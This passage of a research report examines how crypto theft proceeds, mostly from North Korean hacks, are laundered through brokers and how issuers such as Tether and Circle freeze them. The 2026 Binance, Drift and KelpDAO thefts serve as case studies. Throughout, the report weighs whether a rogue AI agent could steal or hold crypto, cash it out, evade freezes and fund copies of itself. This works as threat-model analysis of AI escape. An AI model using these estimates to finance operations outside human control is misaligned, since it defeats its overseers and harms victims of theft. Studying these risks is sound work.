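North Korea can buy little with bitcoin. It has tried to pay for some things directly in tokens, as the first section described, and 38 North's *A Focus On "Cashing Out"* (2026) lists several recent deals, including a 2024 contract to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than 10 million dollars in Tether's stablecoin. But many of these deals were only attempted or proposed, and most are small compared with the Bybit theft. For most purposes the thieves still need bank money or cash.

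North Korean thieves usually get ordinary currency from over-the-counter brokers. In the trade MSMT describes, the thief sends a stablecoin to a broker, usually in China, and the broker keeps a cut and supplies ordinary currency from another source. The two payments share no record, so somebody tracing the tokens sees them arrive at the broker's address, while a bank sees money arrive from what may look like an unrelated customer. MSMT found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or from its programmers' work.

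38 North reports that the brokers buy at a discount but doesn't say how large it is. The Wilson Center expects the North Korean government to receive far less than 1.5 billion dollars, because laundering is expensive and police deliberately raise its cost. Controls can therefore reduce what a thief keeps even when they recover nothing for the victim.

Only a few payments to brokers are public. DL News, summarising MSMT's findings, reports that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert more than 100 million dollars linked to the Bybit theft, and that Russian brokers cashed out at least 60 million dollars of stolen assets. Together, these sums are small compared with what North Korea has stolen.

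Investigators sometimes know who the broker is. In April 2023 the United States charged and sanctioned Wu Huihui, a Chinese trader who had converted millions of dollars in tokens for North Korean hackers, and a Hong Kong associate, Cheng Hung Man. According to 38 North, both were still converting stolen tokens that October. MSMT's member governments gave China Wu's photograph, passport details, six bank accounts and evidence of more than a dozen illicit transactions. China did not indicate that it had acted on any of this. Tracing had identified the broker and the accounts, but the conversions continued because no one with power over those accounts stopped them.

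In two other cases, the authorities or the company holding the money chose to act. Some of the proceeds of a June 2022 theft reached a Russian man in Argentina who exchanged tokens for cash on behalf of North Korean hackers and other criminals. Police there seized 15 million dollars in cash and 121,327 dollars in tokens from him. In Singapore, a payment company converted bitcoin into Tether's stablecoin for a corporate customer, then received a warning that one of the customer's wallets was linked to North Korean hackers. Some of the money had not yet left, so the company was still able to suspend the customer's accounts and freeze everything in them.

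American prosecutors have also won back money from earlier North Korean thefts. In *United States of America v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts*, a federal court in Washington ordered the forfeiture of 145 accounts that investigators had linked to stolen funds. Nobody successfully contested the claim, and the court granted it by default.

The brokers are part of a much larger laundering trade. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than 82 billion dollars in crypto in 2025. Chinese-language laundering networks handled 16.1 billion of that, about 20 percent, through nearly 1,800 wallets, up from only a handful of active wallets a few years earlier. These totals depend on Chainalysis's labels, which were rarely wrong but often incomplete in the test by Lubbertsen and colleagues, so the true figures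 could well be higher.

The networks handled about 44 million dollars a day on average, so the billion dollars from Bybit that Elliptic counted as laundered in six months would equal around 23 days of their business. The theft was enormous for one exchange, but the networks that bought most of the proceeds were already handling far more money from scams and other crimes.

### Huione and the large exchanges

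One of the best-documented laundering businesses was the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in payments, insurance and property. Its main customers included scam centres in Southeast Asia. It also received at least 37.6 million dollars in tokens from North Korean thefts, according to a finding by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) cited by 38 North. The 2.84 billion dollars in the headline of Korea Daily's *North Korea used Cambodian platform to launder $2.84B in cryptocurrency* is MSMT's estimate of everything North Korea stole between January 2024 and September 2025, and most of it has no known connection to Huione.

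On 1 May 2025 FinCEN found Huione to be a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed a rule to cut it off from the American financial system. FinCEN finalized the rule on 14 October. Between those dates, exchanges had a public warning from the US government but no binding order, so how they responded was largely their own choice.

The Coin Laundry, a 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), traced payments from Huione to customers of two of the largest crypto exchanges, Binance and OKX. Reporters took three crypto addresses from one of Huione's own financial reports and followed payments in Tether's stablecoin to more than 35,000 deposit addresses at the two exchanges. Binance customers received at least 408 million dollars from Huione between July 2024 and July 2025. OKX customers received at least 226 million dollars after February 2025,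 including more than 161 million after FinCEN's May finding. On those figures, the average daily flow to OKX roughly doubled after the finding was published.

Both exchanges had recently pleaded guilty in the United States, Binance to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering and OKX to running an illegal money transmitter. Court-appointed monitors were overseeing Binance when much of the Huione money arrived. Binance told ICIJ that it cannot block incoming deposits, but did not say whether it had frozen the money afterwards. OKX said it had restricted some accounts before May. It paused all dealings with Huione after the rule became final in October. ICIJ had already sent it detailed questions by then.

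ICIJ's figures cover only three addresses, so they probably understate the total. But Huione also had ordinary customers, so a payment from it was not necessarily criminal. An exchange had good reason to investigate all of these accounts, though not necessarily to close them all.

During the ten days when the stolen ether passed through an automated swapping service, five deposit addresses at Binance received more than 900 million dollars in ether from that service. The tracing company ChainArgos, which examined the addresses for ICIJ, said that even a bad screening tool should have flagged the deposits. But there was no evidence that the thieves controlled the accounts. More likely, traders who did not know about the theft had bought the ether through the swaps and were depositing it. If Binance had frozen those deposits, it would have blocked stolen tokens, but possibly ones belonging to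 people who had paid for them, and the thieves would still have had the bitcoin they received in the swaps.

The trail is often simpler in ordinary scams. ICIJ and its partners interviewed 45 victims, and in most of their cases the money had gone to accounts at large exchanges. Carrissa Weber, a Canadian, lost more than 25,000 dollars after a false recruiter contacted her in March 2025. The scammers' wallets sent most of their funds to two OKX accounts. OKX could block the money and had long had grounds for suspicion. It says it had been monitoring both accounts closely since November 2024, yet it did not freeze them until October 2025, about two months after ICIJ asked about them.

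Former compliance staff gave ICIJ reasons for such delays. One who had worked at OKX described an endless stream of alerts, with a few minutes to handle each. Another, who worked at Binance until September 2024, spent time on cases worth two or three dollars and often lacked basic facts about customers, such as their home addresses. John Griffin, a finance researcher at the University of Texas, pointed to a financial motive, since exchanges earn fees on every trade, including those of criminals. OKX and Binance replied that they invest heavily in compliance.

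Identity checks did not necessarily reveal who controlled an account either. Binance gave police in Minnesota the files of two customers whose accounts had received money from a fraud. One file gave a home address in a rural Chinese village, and the account had moved more than 7 million dollars within months. The other belonged to a 24-year-old woman from a village in Myanmar, whose account moved 2 million dollars in nine months. Neither file explained where the money came from. Erin West, a former prosecutor who reviewed the files for ICIJ, thought that either criminals using other people's names or trafficked workers in scam centres had opened the accounts. As with the Wangs' shell companies, each account was linked to a real person, and only the amount of money looked wrong.

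### A thief without a broker

North Korea's hackers have spent years building contacts with brokers, but other thieves may have none. In March 2024, insiders on the team running the blockchain game Munchables stole about 17,400 ether from it, worth $62.5 million. MSMT believes the thieves were North Korean programmers working under false names, not members of the country's hacking units. They converted only $6,220 into a usable form and returned the rest the next day, after talks with the founder of the game's blockchain.

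The thieves had to move the ether from a small blockchain to a larger one before they could sell it. The official bridge made everyone wait 14 days. Faster private bridges had so little money available that they limited each transfer to 3 ether, so moving the whole sum would have taken about 5,800 transfers in public view. The thieves were stopped by these delays and limits, not by the police or a token issuer. MSMT concludes that they understood programming much better than laundering and had probably not planned beyond the theft.

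An AI agent that found and exploited a software flaw could be in a similar position. The agents that METR studied inside AI companies were weak at strategic judgement and stealth, roughly the skills the Munchables thieves lacked. To find a buyer, the agent would also have to win the trust of brokers who have reason to suspect a police trap. The amount would not be much of an obstacle, because the million dollars in the earlier example is less than a fortieth of what the Chinese-language networks handle on an average day.

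A thief can also leave stolen bitcoin alone until attention moves elsewhere. One tracing company found in 2022 that North Korea still held $170 million in unlaundered tokens, some of them from thefts in 2017. But North Korea has other income, while an agent that lived on stolen tokens would have to spend some of them almost immediately to keep its servers running, when exchanges and server companies were most likely to be checking for them.

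## Stablecoin freezes: the Binance theft of October 2026

The Bybit thieves took ether, which no issuer could freeze. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about four times as much from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, much of it in dollar stablecoins. The companies that issue those tokens, with some help from others, stopped about $2.85 billion of roughly $6.4 billion. US authorities blame North Korean hackers and North Korea denies involvement, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026).

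### How an issuer freezes a token

Tether is the largest stablecoin issuer, and most of its token, USDT, is on the Tron and Ethereum blockchains. On both, the token's program has three functions that only Tether can use. According to BlockSec, which sells blockchain security and screening tools, the first adds an address to a blacklist, the second removes it, and the third destroys the tokens that a blacklisted address holds. The holder of a blacklisted address can see the tokens but cannot send them.

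A blacklisted address can apparently still receive USDT, although BlockSec says it cannot. *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), by Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, covers every address that Tether froze on the two blockchains between November 2017 and 12 August 2026. Bitquery found that people had paid 918 million dollars into these addresses after Tether froze them. The payers saw an ordinary, successful transfer. An AI agent whose customers kept paying a frozen address would therefore lose its new income as well as its savings.

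According to Bitquery, a single key controls the freezing and destruction of USDT, and the program requires no second approval. BlockSec reports that several Tether officials must approve each freeze. Both can be true, because the program accepts commands from one owner address, which Tether can set up to require several signatures. On Tron, one official submits a freeze and another confirms it, and up to 44 minutes has passed between the two steps. BlockSec cites a report by the news site Cointelegraph that holders moved more than 78 million dollars of illicit USDT during such delays.

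Holders get no warning of a freeze, which usually starts with a police request. Tether works with more than 275 agencies in 59 jurisdictions and needs only a verified request from one of them, not a court order, to freeze an address. BlockSec counts more than 900 such requests over three years, about half from US agencies. Since December 2023 Tether has also frozen every address on the US sanctions list without waiting for a request. In other cases it acts on intelligence from a unit it runs with the Tron network and TRM Labs.

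A freeze leaves the tokens where they are. To transfer their value to someone else, Tether destroys the frozen tokens and issues the same amount of new USDT to the victim or a government, typically after a court has approved the seizure. Destroying the tokens cancels the holder's claim on Tether's reserves, and Tether keeps the matching reserves until it issues replacements.

Tether built these functions into its token years before any law required them. The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens. According to BlockSec, the act treats these issuers as financial institutions under US anti-money-laundering law. A foreign issuer such as Tether must show that it can carry out lawful US orders, including freezes. Issuers have until mid-2028 to comply fully. In the European Union, sanctions regulations require firms to freeze the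 funds of listed people and companies, including their crypto.

### How many freezes, and how late

BlockSec counted 4,163 addresses that Tether blacklisted in 2025, which held $1.26 billion at the time. Bitquery separately counted 4,166 freezes that year. The totals match if the three addresses that BlockSec found on the list twice are each counted twice.

Tether also destroyed 698 million dollars of USDT in 2025. BlockSec compares this with the 1.26 billion and concludes that Tether eventually destroyed over half of what it froze, but that doesn't follow, because the 698 million includes tokens frozen before 2025. In the largest of eight destructions on 18 June 2025, for example, Tether destroyed 87 million dollars at an address it had frozen in November 2023.

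BlockSec reports that Tether removed 383 addresses from the blacklist in 2025, which would be 9 percent of 4,163, but it gives a removal rate of 3.6 percent. The lower rate counts only the 150 addresses that Tether both froze and released that year. Another 231 had been on the list since earlier years. The remaining two may be the two addresses that Tether released during the year and then froze again.

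In 2025, 75 percent of the frozen money was in 275 addresses that each held at least a million dollars. A third of all frozen addresses were already empty. But Tether also freezes much smaller amounts, with a median of about 53,000 dollars on Ethereum and 65,000 on Tron since 2017. The wallet with one million dollars from the first section would be an unusually large target.

Freezes have since become more frequent. Bitquery counts 11,045 addresses that Tether froze from 2017 to 12 August 2026. They held 5.85 billion dollars when frozen, of which Tether had destroyed 1.43 billion. *Stablecoin Giant Tether Reportedly Sought a 20% Cut to Return Stolen Crypto* (Torpey, 2026) cites BlockSec data showing that all issuers together froze about 9 billion dollars in 2026 up to 20 November, with Tether freezing more than 7 billion of that.

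These totals are hard to reconcile. BlockSec counted 3.29 billion dollars of Tether freezes from 2023 to 2025, so at most 2.56 billion of Bitquery's total can come from the first seven and a half months of 2026. To pass 7 billion by 20 November, Tether would have needed to freeze at least 4.4 billion more in 14 weeks, and the Binance theft accounts for less than half of that. Either Tether froze far more than usual that autumn or the newer data cover a broader category.

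A freeze is useful only if the money is still at the address. Bitquery measured how long Tether took to freeze addresses after they first received USDT, and how much of the money had already left by then.

| Time from first funds to freeze | Share already gone, Ethereum | Share already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
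| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery concludes that Tether's success depends almost entirely on speed. The table probably overstates the effect of speed, because an address in use for six months will have paid out more than one in use for a week even if nobody was trying to avoid a freeze. Bitquery acknowledges that its figures include ordinary spending. Still, only about a fifth of the freezes in 2026 came within the first week, so most thieves have had plenty of time to move their money.

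Tether's record is much better when a government tells it which address to freeze. Bitquery found that all 180 Ethereum and Tron addresses on the US sanctions list were frozen. Finding other addresses to freeze is slower. Moving tokens to a new address does not always prevent a freeze. Tether later froze the addresses that received about $629 million from addresses that had themselves been frozen quickly.

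### The night of 29 October

The thieves emptied Binance's "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet so that the exchange can pay withdrawals. Binance keeps most of its customers' assets in offline wallets. According to Binance's own report, summarised in *Inside the hour that froze $2.3 billion* (Chowdhary, 2026), the thieves used a compromised employee computer and the company's internal AI tool on 20 October to reach two engineers who worked on its wallets. Nine days later they broke into the system that signs transfers. Binance's investigation did not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft on its own.

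TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) reports that the thieves took money on ten blockchains. Most of it left in about 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026). The timeline below combines Chowdhary's account with Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on TRM's data. Times are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

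| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The main transfers out of Binance begin |
| About 20:24 | The thieves make their main sweep |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security collective SEAL, suspects a theft and contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million of its stablecoin, USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance says publicly that it is investigating a "potential security issue" |
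| 21:18 | Circle announces that it has frozen more than $800 million |
| About 21:25 | Tether announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's Security Council takes about $30 million in tokens out of the thieves' wallet |
| 00:30 | TRM Labs counts about $2.7 billion frozen |

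Nobody alerted Tether until Monahan's message, 33 minutes after the transfers began. Tether made its first large freeze 23 minutes later. Tether and Circle both acted before Binance had said anything in public. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, report that requests from Binance and the US government prompted the freezes. Until recently Circle had waited for a court order before freezing funds, but it did not wait for one that night.

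Tether and Circle matter so much because their two main tokens make up 86 percent of all stablecoins in circulation. The other freezes added less than 100 million dollars, but the one on Arbitrum is notable because it involved ether. Arbitrum is a separate network that runs on top of Ethereum. Its Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over the network, moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens out of the thieves' wallet without using the thieves' key.

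Ether can therefore be frozen on a network whose operators are able and willing to intervene. Ethereum's operators did not intervene, and the thieves kept more than 420,000 ether, about 50 times what the council took from them. Ripple could freeze its dollar token but not XRP, the older token associated with the company, and the thieves had taken about $296 million of XRP in the first four minutes.

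Novaknown compares the 42% of stolen funds frozen after the Binance theft with about 3% in the weeks after the Bybit theft. It attributes the difference to the mix of tokens rather than a better response. The mix was certainly the main reason, but speed also mattered because the thieves were already getting rid of their USDT.

The thieves sold about 325 million USDT, put 300 million into one lending platform and deposited 60 million at another. Tether froze about 1.77 billion USDT, or about 72 percent of the stolen USDT if no more of it escaped the freeze. In Bitquery's data, by contrast, 41 to 72 percent of the money had already left even the addresses that Tether froze within their first week.

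### Why the totals differ

Published figures differ by up to 200 million dollars for the stolen money and by several hundred million for the frozen money. The shares in the table are calculated from each source's own numbers, except Elliptic's share, which comes from Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

| Who counted | Stolen | Stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
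| TRM Labs, 30 October | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% |
| Chainalysis | About $6.4 billion | About $2.8 billion | 44% |
| Binance, 3 November | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion | 45% |
| Elliptic, 5 November | $6.43 billion | About $2.83 billion | 44% |

Part of the variation comes from prices. According to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026), TRM valued the same stolen tokens at 6.36 billion dollars when they left Binance and at 6.23 billion by the time it reported.

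The frozen total also depends on when it was counted. Binance reported 2.54 billion dollars at 23:35 on the first night and about 3 billion the next day. TRM's count of 2.7 billion included about 825 million from Circle, whereas Weeks and Kharif give Circle's total as 1.1 billion. Using their figure would raise TRM's count to almost 3 billion. By 12 November, US authorities were using a figure of more than 2.7 billion (Sinkewicz, 2026, *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*). By all of these counts, somewhat less than half of the money was stopped.

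### The price of escape

The thieves evidently knew about the freeze function, because they accepted a bad price to get out of USDT quickly. For their 325 million USDT they received about 122,300 ether. Chainalysis valued that ether at 285 million dollars, which makes the loss

(325 − 285) / 325 = 12.3 percent

The price per coin gives the same result. The thieves paid about 2,657 dollars per ether when the market price was between 2,300 and 2,350.

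They then lost more because ether fell. Basis Desk listed it at 2,249 dollars on 5 November, which made the 122,300 ether worth about 275 million. If the thieves still held all of it, they had lost 50 million dollars, or 15 percent of what they started with. The fall since the night of the theft cut the value of their whole holding of 420,000 ether by between 21 and 42 million dollars. Ether could equally have risen, so this is a risk of holding it, not a fixed cost. But the USDT would have kept its value if Tether had not been able to freeze it.

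The thieves got even less value per USDT from the 60 million they deposited at a lending platform. They borrowed about 19,760 ether against it, then worth around 46 million dollars. If they never repay the loan, they will have given up 23 percent of the money to get the rest in ether.

According to a Bitquery analysis cited by Novaknown, the thieves lost a total of about 119 million dollars to bad prices. About 60 million of this went to traders and bots that exploit price differences, and most of the rest went to the people who process Ethereum's transactions and those who supply tokens for trading. These recipients may not have known whose money it was. The loss was less than 2 percent of what the thieves took, and the freezes cost them about 24 times as much as the bad prices did.

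A discount of 12 percent would cost an agent with a million dollars in USDT about 123,000 dollars. In practice it would probably lose far less, because a million dollars is only 0.3 percent of what the thieves sold, too little to move the price of ether much. The thieves had to sell hundreds of millions of dollars very quickly, and there were not enough buyers at the normal price. The threat of a freeze can therefore cost a thief who rushes to sell a very large sum a lot of money, but it costs a small holder whom nobody has reported yet hardly anything.

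### The money that got away

On 31 October the FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked crypto services to block them. The request explicitly included the operators of THORChain, a service that swaps tokens between blockchains and says it does not block transactions. By 27 November, Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than 600 million dollars of the stolen crypto had passed through THORChain, according to AsiaOne. Elliptic warned that the estimate could include some of the money more than once.

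TRM estimated that THORChain earned up to a million dollars in fees from these swaps, less than 0.2 percent of the 600 million. The thieves had paid 12 percent to get rid of USDT under threat of a freeze, but once they held tokens that nobody could freeze, they could take their time and move them very cheaply.

Some of the money then went into coinjoins, mixers that use joint bitcoin transactions. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that Elliptic had traced 149 million dollars into them. Five days later, AsiaOne reported Elliptic's figure as 342 million.

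On 22 November, about 2.35 billion dollars was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital. This was about two thirds of the 3.5 billion that escaped the freezes, though some of it may have moved between wallets since the theft. The rest probably includes coins in joint transactions, tokens left at lending platforms and losses from falling prices.

The Bybit thieves moved much faster, converting about a billion dollars of ether into bitcoin within eleven days. The Binance thieves may be slower because they are under less pressure. Once no issuer can freeze the tokens, the only risk in waiting is that their price will fall.

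None of the researchers estimated how much the thieves had turned into cash by late November. Elliptic said the thieves would still need a service such as an over-the-counter broker to do so, and TRM's head of policy, Ari Redbord, expected the laundering to take months or even years. He added that North Korea would profit from cashing out even a small part. The total taken was around a sixth of the country's estimated annual economic output. At the earlier example's price of a dollar an hour per copy, one percent of the $3.5 billion would pay to run about 4,000 copies of an AI agent for a year.

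### Getting frozen tokens back

Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and said it had set aside more than 6.34 billion dollars to do so. It therefore has the strongest interest in recovering the frozen tokens. According to *Binance Hack Money* (Stone, 2026), the US Justice Department said on 12 November that it had court approval to seize or restrain more than 1.2 billion dollars. This money is part of the 2.7 billion already frozen. By mid-November the department had not returned any of it or said when it would.

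Earlier victims have waited much longer. In June 2020, hackers stole 50 million dollars from Bittok, a crypto exchange in Singapore. Tether froze some of the stolen USDT, but more than six years later Bittok still had not received it. According to Torpey's summary of emails seen by Bloomberg, a lawyer for Tether told the company that had bought Bittok about a 20 percent "reissuance fee" on any frozen tokens Tether might return. People involved in other recoveries told Bloomberg that some victims had been repaid only in instalments and charged the same kind of fee.

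It is unclear how common such fees are. Bloomberg did not report that Bittok paid one, or that 20 percent is Tether's general rate for stolen tokens. Tether does publish a fee for a different situation. If someone sends tokens to an unsupported address by mistake, Tether may keep up to 10 percent of the amount or 1,000 dollars, whichever is greater.

Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, told Bloomberg that in civil cases the company reissues tokens "in steps" in case other people turn out to have a claim to them, and that there is no law or guidance on how to proceed. A spokesperson said that the fees help pay for recovery and legal costs, and that Tether had reissued $1.2 billion of USDT so far. Bitquery found that Tether had destroyed $1.43 billion by August, so Tether seems to replace most of what it destroys.

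Ardoino's explanation is partly reasonable, since several victims may claim the same balance and a company that paid the wrong one might have to pay twice. But it does not justify a percentage fee, because returning 50 million dollars is not ten times as much work as returning 5 million. Tether also keeps the reserves backing the tokens while they are frozen, so it has little financial reason to hurry.

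This is a serious weakness in the system for victims, but it hardly affects how well a freeze restrains a thief. The person who stole Bittok's frozen USDT has also been unable to spend it for six years.

Some of the people who wait have not stolen anything. Tether had released 1,303 frozen addresses by August 2026. Bitquery found that tracing companies had only ever labelled four of them as linked to crime, and it concludes that Tether had frozen the rest by mistake. The lack of a label is weak evidence of a mistake, because around 95 percent of the addresses still frozen have no label either. But labelled addresses were at least twelve times as common among those still frozen as among those released, so mistakes probably explain many of the releases.

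Tether can take a long time to release a frozen address. BlockSec gives a median wait of 18 days, but it looked only at addresses frozen and released within 2025, which excludes any wait longer than a year. Bitquery included all releases since 2017 and found a median of 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum.

An AI agent that earned its money honestly could have its funds frozen in the same way, for instance if a customer paid it in stolen USDT. Bitquery found no published procedure for appealing to Tether. An agent without a legal identity would probably need a person or company to argue its case, and would have to cover its running costs in the meantime with money held elsewhere. At a dollar an hour, running one copy for 386 days would cost about $9,300.

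## Late or partial freezes: Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget in 2026

Freezes stopped nearly half of the money taken from Binance. In three earlier thefts in 2026, from Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget, thieves took about 965 million dollars in all. Token issuers and network operators stopped less than 8 percent of that, and one intervention accounted for almost all of the amount stopped.

### Drift: six hours in a token that Circle could freeze

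On 1 April 2026, thieves stole about 285 million dollars from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, in roughly 12 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean group. Some of the stolen money was already in USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin. The thieves converted other tokens into USDC, moved most of the money to Ethereum within hours and swapped it for ether there.

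They therefore held most of the money for a while in a token that Circle could freeze. According to the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz (2026), they moved 232 million dollars in USDC, or 81 percent of the total, between the two blockchains in more than 100 transactions over about six hours. They used Circle's own bridge, during US business hours. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen crypto, posted about the transfers as they happened, pressed Circle to act, and wrote that "Circle was asleep."

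Circle did not freeze the money. It told critics that it freezes tokens only when legally required, for instance after a sanctions listing or a court order, and that it had received no such order.

In the Binance theft, Circle froze funds 59 minutes after the transfers began. If the money in the April theft crossed the bridge at an even pace, the same delay would have let about $38 million through and left more than $190 million to freeze. When TRM published its account weeks later, the ether the thieves had bought with the money had not moved since the day of the theft. TRM expects this group to take months or years to cash out.

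### Circle's defence

Circle published its defence, *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), nine days after the theft. It describes freezing as a legal duty that the company carries out only when an appropriate authority compels it, and argues that this rule also protects every other holder of USDC from arbitrary or politically motivated freezes. At a conference in Seoul later that month, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that Circle would act on instructions from police or courts, and that letting companies decide for themselves would create a "moral quandary", according to Bankless' *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack*.

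Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest saw the same problem. The Defiant quoted him as asking, "Why freeze the Drift hacker but not that sketchy Nigerian fraud wallet?" He also conceded that the stolen money would probably help pay for North Korea's weapons. On the other side, ZachXBT published a list of 15 incidents since 2022 in which, he alleged, Circle had failed to act on more than 420 million dollars in total. BlockEden.xyz accused Circle of enforcing its rules selectively.

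Tether's record supports part of Circle's argument, since Tether freezes addresses without a court order and has often taken months to release them. Circle's policy would be safer for a small holder without a lawyer, including an AI agent that had earned its money honestly.

But a wrongful freeze is easier to correct than a late one. The issuer can lift a wrongful freeze, although the holder may suffer badly in the meantime. If the freeze comes too late, the issuer cannot recall stablecoins that the thief has already exchanged for ether. A policy of waiting for a court order therefore favours thieves, because almost every competent thief can move the money before a judge signs one.

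Circle largely accepts this. It says the tools for faster intervention exist but the law does not yet fully authorise their use. It has asked for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for companies that act quickly against illicit transfers. It also wants trading platforms to build in automatic halts, so that the issuer is not the only one that can stop a theft.

By October, Circle was acting faster than its April statement would suggest. Weeks and Kharif reported that the US government had requested the freeze of the Binance money. That request might satisfy Allaire's version of the policy, which allowed for instructions from police, but it is harder to reconcile with the written version, which says an authority must legally compel Circle to act. The speed of the October freeze suggests that policy held Circle back in April more than technology did.

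### KelpDAO: ether moved without the thieves' key

On 18 April, thieves took 116,500 rsETH, worth about 292 million dollars, from KelpDAO, a crypto investment service. The token represents ether that customers have deposited. According to Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026), the thieves used stolen tokens as collateral to borrow ether from lending platforms. This left one platform, Aave, with more than 200 million dollars of debt that nobody was likely to repay. Freezing the collateral at that point would have hurt the lenders, because the thieves already had the ether.

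The thieves then left about 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, the network whose Security Council also intervened after the Binance theft. TRM calls the thieves' decision almost inexplicable, because a small group can intervene on Arbitrum far more easily than on Ethereum. Any nine of the council's twelve members, acting together, can change Arbitrum's core programs without delay.

Arbitrum froze the ETH at 11:26 pm New York time on 20 April, two to three days after the theft, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze a day later, but Bloomberg had reported it by the morning of 21 April, so the earlier date must be right.

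Arbitrum accepts certain instructions from Ethereum through a program called the inbox. The council replaced the inbox with a version that could make an instruction appear to come from any address. It used that version to order a transfer as if from the thieves' address, then restored the original. All of this happened in a single operation, so no one else could use the altered program. The ether went to an address where only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it. The council took ether worth between 71 and 75 million dollars, depending on the price used, or about a quarter of the amount stolen.

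The council's authority comes from the constitution of the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the network. According to TheCCPress (2026), the constitution grants emergency powers when users' funds are in imminent danger. Arbitrum also said it acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity. That is less than a court order, and it is unclear whether law enforcement asked for the freeze or only supplied information.

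Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved, but several worried about the precedent. One of them, Robby Greenfield, called the outcome "unambiguously good" but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that deals with Arbitrum through Ethereum. Nothing in the method limits it to recovering stolen money. Greenfield wanted a written framework for its use and a plan for eventually giving it up. Another member complained that Arbitrum had published no criteria for when the council may bypass a vote. NewsBTC also pointed out that a governance body had overridden the normal finality of funds on a blockchain.

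Greenfield also described how Aave, which lacked such a power, had to put changes to its lending rules through a slower governance process and could not make them before the damage spread. The forum members who objected mostly wanted Arbitrum to limit and document the council's power, and few thought Arbitrum should have left the ether with the thieves.

By taking a quarter of the money, the council may have hastened the loss of the rest. TRM says this alerted the thieves and made them rush to launder what remained. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that activity picked up shortly afterwards, with about 175 million dollars being moved. The thieves swapped about that much ether for bitcoin, mostly through THORChain. TRM also says this hacking group normally follows such a pattern, so it would probably have sold the ether anyway, but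 more slowly.

In its notice, Arbitrum left the fate of the frozen ether to a later governance decision, without setting a date or naming who would receive the money. KelpDAO's customers and Aave's lenders could both have a claim, because the thieves had borrowed the ether against stolen collateral.

### Networks that halted or reversed their ledgers

Operators of smaller networks have intervened more drastically. *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great's running log of crypto failures, includes three cases from 2026.

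On Cronos, a blockchain launched by the exchange Crypto.com, an attacker borrowed around 120 million dollars against nearly worthless collateral. The attacker had moved about 9.2 million dollars to Ethereum by the time the operators halted the chain. The operators then restored the ledger to its state before the attack, which cancelled every transaction anyone had made since. Cronos was offline for almost 24 hours. Coordination was easy because Cronos has few operators and Crypto.com controls many of them. Critics said the halt proved how little independence the network had.

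The operators of another network, Cosmos Hub, also paused it for about a day after an attacker took control of applications holding $9.5 million on a connected blockchain. The attacker got away with $1.8 million. During the pause, the operators agreed to move about 1.73 million of the network's own tokens from the attacker's wallet to one managed by several of the companies that run the network. Like Arbitrum's council, they did this without the attacker's cooperation.

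After attackers exploited a flaw in Ravencoin, a smaller relative of bitcoin, the two companies that dominate it began reversing about four days of its transactions. This would also cancel legitimate payments, so a shopkeeper who had already handed over goods could lose the money for them.

The methods differ in how many other people they affect. Arbitrum's council moved the tokens at one address and said that no other user was affected. A halt stops everyone's transactions while it lasts, and a reversal also cancels payments that people reasonably thought were final. None of these methods can recover money that has already left the network, so the attackers on Cronos and Cosmos Hub kept what they had moved to Ethereum before the halts.

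The Cosmos Hub case also shows that operators will sometimes stop a whole network over less than $10 million, so a thief who takes a fairly modest amount cannot count on being ignored.

### Bitget: 318,000 dollars frozen

The theft from the exchange Bitget on 24 September was the largest of the three. Bitget first put its loss at 351.6 million dollars and then raised the figure to 387.5 million. Mascellino (2026), in *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach*, explains that the first count had missed some transfers of the cryptocurrency Zcash and some on the Tron blockchain. The thieves had not taken more money in the meantime, so the higher figure is more accurate.

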